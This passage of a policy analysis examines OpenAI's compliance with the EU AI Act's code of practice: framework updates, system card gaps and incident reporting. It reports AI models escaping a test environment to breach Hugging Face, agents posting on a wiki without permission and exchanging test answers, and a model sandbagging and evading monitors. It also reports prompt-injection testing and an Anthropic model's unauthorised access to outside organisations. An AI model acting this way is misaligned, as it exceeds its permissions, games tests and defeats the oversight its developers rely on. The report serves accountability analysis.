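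OpenAI also promises to assess its Framework at least once every 12 months, counting from the "Effective Dates" of the Californian law and the Code, but it does not specify the date for the Code. Under the chapter, the 12 months start when a model is placed on the market, so the deadline for GPT-5 is 7 August 2026. OpenAI does not appear to have published an assessment, and neither the chapter nor OpenAI's own document requires it to publish one.

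OpenAI promises to publish a changelog with reasons within 30 days for material updates to the Frontier Governance Framework. The chapter requires less disclosure to the public but more to the AI Office, which must receive a changelog and a version number with every update, material or not.

The May document has no version number, and OpenAI seems not to have published a revised version or changelog by early December 2026. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' policy pages, recorded a change to the framework's web page on 4 September, but only to links to related articles. So either OpenAI decided that its first Critical rating required no material change to the document, or it has not yet published a revision.

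### A system card beside a Model Report

System cards are the closest public equivalent to Model Reports. The GPT-6 Astra card covers some of the required contents thoroughly and others hardly at all:

| A Model Report must include | What the GPT-6 Astra system card offers |
|---|---|
| The model's architecture, training method and data | A few general sentences on training and data |
| A justification for accepting each systemic risk | A Critical cyber rating and many comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol, but no EU risk tiers |
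| Test methods and results | Extensive results, often with their limitations |
| At least five random samples from each relevant evaluation | Chosen examples of the model's reasoning |
| Safeguards and their limits | Detailed descriptions of monitoring and resistance to misuse |
| Available reports from external evaluators | Results from outside testers, including the security company Gray Swan |
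| Changes in the wider risk landscape | A warning that the model's reasoning has become harder to monitor |

The card is strongest on testing. In one evaluation, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and planted a second target that they could attack to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. OpenAI cautions that this does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use. Gray Swan tested whether instructions hidden in outside material could make the model act against its user. With 15 attempts per scenario, these attacks had an estimated success rate of 8.5% against Astra and 27% against Sol.

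These results show that Astra is safer than Sol in several ways, but a Model Report has to justify accepting the remaining risk. A model can improve on its predecessor and still be too dangerous, particularly if it is also more capable.

The card contains evidence relevant to the loss-of-control tiers. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. Tier 2 describes a model that can evade detection *reliably*, including monitoring of its written reasoning, so Astra may fall below it, but OpenAI doesn't state in the card whether it does.

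### OpenAI's account and outside assessments

On 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, OpenAI described its compliance in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026). It cites testing before release, system cards, outside testers, work with American and British government institutes, and the two frameworks, and says it has strengthened its approach "in line with the EU framework". The document gives no filing dates and does not mention sending a Model Report to the AI Office. OpenAI's help page on the AI Act points readers to the frameworks, system cards and training-data summaries, but does not mention sending a Model Report either. These omissions are weak evidence about whether OpenAI has filed one, because the chapter does not require it to announce its filings.

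The Midas Project made the most specific outside criticism in September, pointing out that OpenAI had published no risk tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, and no assessment of loss of control. Forlini also reported that the system cards did not mention the tiers. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied with California's law, and that the Frontier Governance Framework explains how its existing practices align with legal requirements.

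That reply does not explain the missing tiers. OpenAI says in its document that it will publish details of its systemic risk assessments in system cards or other reports at launch, and that it uses the tiers to estimate those risks where practicable. The Midas Project's complaint concerns Californian law, and OpenAI may have given the tiers to the AI Office in its Model Reports. But the public has not yet seen tiers for any of these three models under the system described in May.

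No independent review appears to have tested the Frontier Governance Framework against the Code measure by measure. Such a review would also be complicated by providers' freedom to set their own safety criteria, which Martino Lena criticised in Tech Policy Press in November 2026. She cites OpenAI's scoring of refusals and its decision to release Astra although the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI treated the model's alignment as the main safeguard and said it would not accept a further loss of monitorability. She argues that better science alone cannot settle whether that was the right trade-off.

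She proposes a public list, kept by the AI Office, of the points in a model's life where companies make such judgements. Companies would still be free to make each choice but would have to disclose and explain it. This would make OpenAI's choices easier to compare with those of other companies, though the AI Office would still not know how much risk is too much. It would also help with the May document's most important gap for enforcement, the lack of any stated point at which OpenAI would have to stop.

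## Has OpenAI reported serious incidents, and how has the AI Office responded?

In 2026 OpenAI reported at least one incident to the AI Office, a break-in by its models at the AI company Hugging Face. It probably reported another involving a German-language wiki, although press accounts conflict. By mid-September it had not formally reported a third, involving the software registry RubyGems. The AI Office has used its new powers to demand information from leading developers, reportedly including OpenAI. As of early December, the Office did not appear to have announced any finding of breach or any fine.

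### What counts as a serious incident

Article 55 requires OpenAI to report serious incidents "without undue delay", in the wording that act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the start of the Act's definition, under which a serious incident is an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system". It must lead, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four results:

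- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

An event counts as a serious incident only if it results in one of these harms, so a model escaping its developer's control would not count if none of them followed.

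Commitment 9 of the Code turns "without undue delay" into deadlines for an initial report, which depend on the type of harm:

| Harm linked to the model | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying itself out of the company's systems | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
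| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when OpenAI becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. OpenAI must then update the report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that. The Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity breaches by name, so the five-day deadline for reporting them gives the AI Office a clearer standard than the Act does.

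The Code also uses the term "near misses", a wider category that does not appear in the Act. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that signatories must consider near misses when identifying risks, reassessing their Framework and updating a Model Report. A near miss can therefore require OpenAI to reconsider whether a model is safe enough, even if OpenAI does not have to file an incident report.

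The Code states that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing", to reassure companies that might hesitate to report a doubtful case for fear of appearing to admit fault. According to act legal, the Commission takes the same position on the reporting template it published in November 2025.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities internally, the models escaped their closed environment and broke into some systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models had caused it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

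OpenAI also informed the AI Office, as Bastians and Herbosch (2026) note in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. If the five-day deadline applied, the initial report was due by 26 July at the latest, because OpenAI publicly acknowledged its models' role on 21 July. The filing date does not appear to be public.

OpenAI saw models escaping the test environment in late May, before the breach, and let the evaluation continue, according to its technical report, which is covered in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). If those escapes caused none of the harms listed in the Act, they were probably near misses. OpenAI would not have had to file an incident report about them, but the Code expects companies to consider such events in their risk assessments.

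### The German-language wiki

From May 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks without a person guiding each step) left about 18,000 messages on DSEwiki, a largely dormant site for German-speaking programmers. They used it to exchange answers to test questions. They had permission to read the site but not to post on it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). Independent researchers published the story on 4 September. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode.

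OpenAI seems to have known about it for much longer. Euractiv's *Quand les agents d'OpenAI prennent le contrôle de votre site web* reports that the researchers found internet addresses linked to OpenAI had visited the wiki in June and July, apparently to follow the agents. Reuters also reported that the company knew about the incident and chose not to make it public. The site's administrator, Helmut Leitner, learned of it only on 27 August, when the researchers contacted him.

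Sources disagree about whether OpenAI reported the wiki to the AI Office. On 7 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters who asked about it, "We have indeed received an incident report", according to an AFP story in Deccan Chronicle, *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026). The Belgian news agency Belga and Reuters also understood him to mean a report from OpenAI on the wiki. On 18 September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had not reported it.

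Regnier's statement is the stronger evidence. Euractiv does not attribute its claim about the wiki to the Commission, but links to its own earlier article on the Commission's warning that incident reports are not a box-ticking exercise. Regnier gave that warning when he confirmed the report. The Commission does not seem to have corrected him, so OpenAI probably did file something. But Regnier may have been thinking of the Hugging Face report, or OpenAI may have sent a less formal document than Article 55 requires.

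Regnier would not say when the report arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. If OpenAI waited until the researchers published, it filed at least two months after apparently finding the agents' posts, well past even the 15-day deadline.

That would be a breach of the Code only if the wiki episode was a serious incident, and Hennis argues that it hardly fits the definition. Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and no published account identifies a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. Unwanted messages on a dormant wiki also fall far short of serious harm to property. Leitner told Euractiv that the episode was more of an opportunity than a catastrophe. OpenAI may therefore have reported the episode without being required to.

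Hennis suggests that one reason for doing so was that OpenAI had just promised to disclose more, and a narrow reading of the law would have been hard to reconcile with that promise. He also notes that the Code lists monitoring public forums among the methods a company may use to watch its models after release. OpenAI could have found the wiki posts this way, but no public source shows how it found them.

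### RubyGems

RubyGems is an online registry of software for the Ruby programming language. In September, independent researchers said that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May, in part by looking for ways to exploit a recently discovered vulnerability. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. It said it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit any vulnerability.

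A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no official incident report. The facts in Euractiv's article do not establish a breach of the EU's rules, although its headline presents the case as a failure to report. There was probably nothing to report if OpenAI's account is correct, and even if the researchers are correct, an attempt that did no damage might be only a near miss.

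Euractiv also suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly, since it reported only the most serious of the three cases. That inference depends on OpenAI not having reported the wiki case. If Regnier was right, OpenAI reported a case in which nobody has shown serious harm, and it is harder to tell how OpenAI interprets the duty.

### OpenAI's own rules for reporting misalignment

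OpenAI described the wiki episode as misalignment, meaning that models acted in ways their developer did not intend. It promised a framework within weeks for disclosing such events (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*). OpenAI published its misalignment-reporting framework on 16 September and disclosed further cases of misalignment in the same post. Euractiv describes the framework as internal and meant for reporting incidents faster.

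The framework could help with events that the law misses, such as agents defying their instructions without causing serious damage. The Code's deadlines depend on harm, so they do not clearly apply to these events. Such events can still be valuable evidence about loss of control, and the AI Office would presumably want to know about them before a more harmful one occurs.

But the framework is OpenAI's own policy, which it can rewrite at any time, whereas the AI Office can hold OpenAI to Commitment 9. At the end of November, more than two months after OpenAI published the framework, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) still described companies as deciding how, when and what to report after AI systems break out of their limits.

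### Does the duty cover internal tests?

The Hugging Face case is a better candidate for a serious incident than the wiki case because it caused serious trouble for another company. But it happened during an internal test, and Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before the provider places it on the market. OpenAI has said the model chiefly responsible for the breach was an internal research model it never released.

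*The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a paper by Küsters published by the German think tank cep, concludes from the exemption that the breach likely falls outside the Act's reporting rules, which would make OpenAI's report to the AI Office voluntary.

The main counter-argument is that a released model also took part. DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology companies, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol was involved and is available in Europe, so its provider has a duty to report serious incidents. This argument is strong if Sol was already on the EU market when the breach happened. The exact dates could matter, because GPT-5.6 came out only that summer. If Sol was already on sale, it would not help OpenAI to argue that it was testing the model at the time rather than supplying it, because the exemption covers only testing before a model reaches the market.

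The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but that limit fits this case poorly. The Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. OpenAI's evaluation ended up inside another company's systems, but OpenAI intended it to stay in a closed environment.

Another argument for requiring companies to report accidents during development is that Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks from developing a model. It would be odd to require a company to control those risks but not to report an accident that results from them. However, Article 55 mentions development in the duty to assess and mitigate risks, not in the duty to report incidents. The argument also may not cover a research model that never reaches the market, because its developer may never become its provider under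 the Act.

Because the chapter covers a model's whole lifecycle, the AI Office has a basis for questioning OpenAI about its internal tests. This doesn't settle the dispute over the law, because a voluntary code cannot remove a legal exemption.

Bastians and Herbosch, writing in Lawfare in October, conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The strongest argument for a duty to report depends on the involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol, and it would not apply to a breach involving only unreleased models, even if the damage were the same or worse. This is a serious weakness in the rules, since developers normally test their most capable models internally before releasing them. A model escaping during those tests would be the kind of loss of control that the chapter asks companies to prevent.

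When The Next Web examined the case in September, neither OpenAI nor the Commission had said publicly whether the agents on the wiki ran on released or unreleased models.

### What the AI Office has done

Until August 2026 the AI Office could receive OpenAI's reports and discuss them with the company, but could not compel it to answer. Since 2 August it has been able to demand documents and information, get access to models to run its own evaluations, and order a company to correct a problem or reduce a risk, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For OpenAI the 3% limit is higher, because its turnover is above €500 million.

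The Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It can impose fines for breaking the substantive rules, refusing to carry out corrective measures, or supplying incomplete information. It could therefore fine a provider for a careless answer to the AI Office even if the underlying incident was not reportable.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. That week Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed to Euractiv that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time. She said it had asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but she did not name the companies, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA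 de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

Virkkunen gave more detail on 9 October to the scientific panel that advises on enforcing the Act. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that she said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. One of the requests' three topics was security, including whether companies run models in environments the models cannot escape. In Dublin on 14 October, she listed the other two as external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, again without naming any company.

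The question about closed environments suggests that the AI Office believes it may ask about internal testing, regardless of lawyers' views on the exemption. This is a fairly cautious approach, because the AI Office can learn how OpenAI contains its models without first deciding whether the Hugging Face breach was a reportable incident. The answers may also help it judge whether companies meet the chapter's requirements on security and independent testing.

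Press reports named OpenAI. On 9 October the German news agency dpa-AFX reported in *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after several cyberattacks by AI systems. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) then reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's summary of the Euronews report, the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests. The report linked the requests to the Hugging Face breach and an incident in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

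OpenAI very likely received a request, given these reports and Virkkunen's description of the recipients. The claim that its voluntary documents were insufficient is less certain, because it rests on Euronews alone. Even if the claim is correct, it does not mean that OpenAI withheld anything improperly, since the AI Office may have wanted more detail than OpenAI had offered.

It is also unclear how closely the requests concern particular incidents. Virkkunen described a broad exercise covering the leading developers, while Euronews described an investigation into two breaches. The same questions could serve both purposes. The wiki and RubyGems cases became public only in September, so the 24 August requests were probably not a response to them, unless OpenAI had already told the AI Office privately.

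OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply, and the Commission has not announced a decision on any of the three incidents. On 2 December, Mätzler was still drawing lessons for providers from the August requests.
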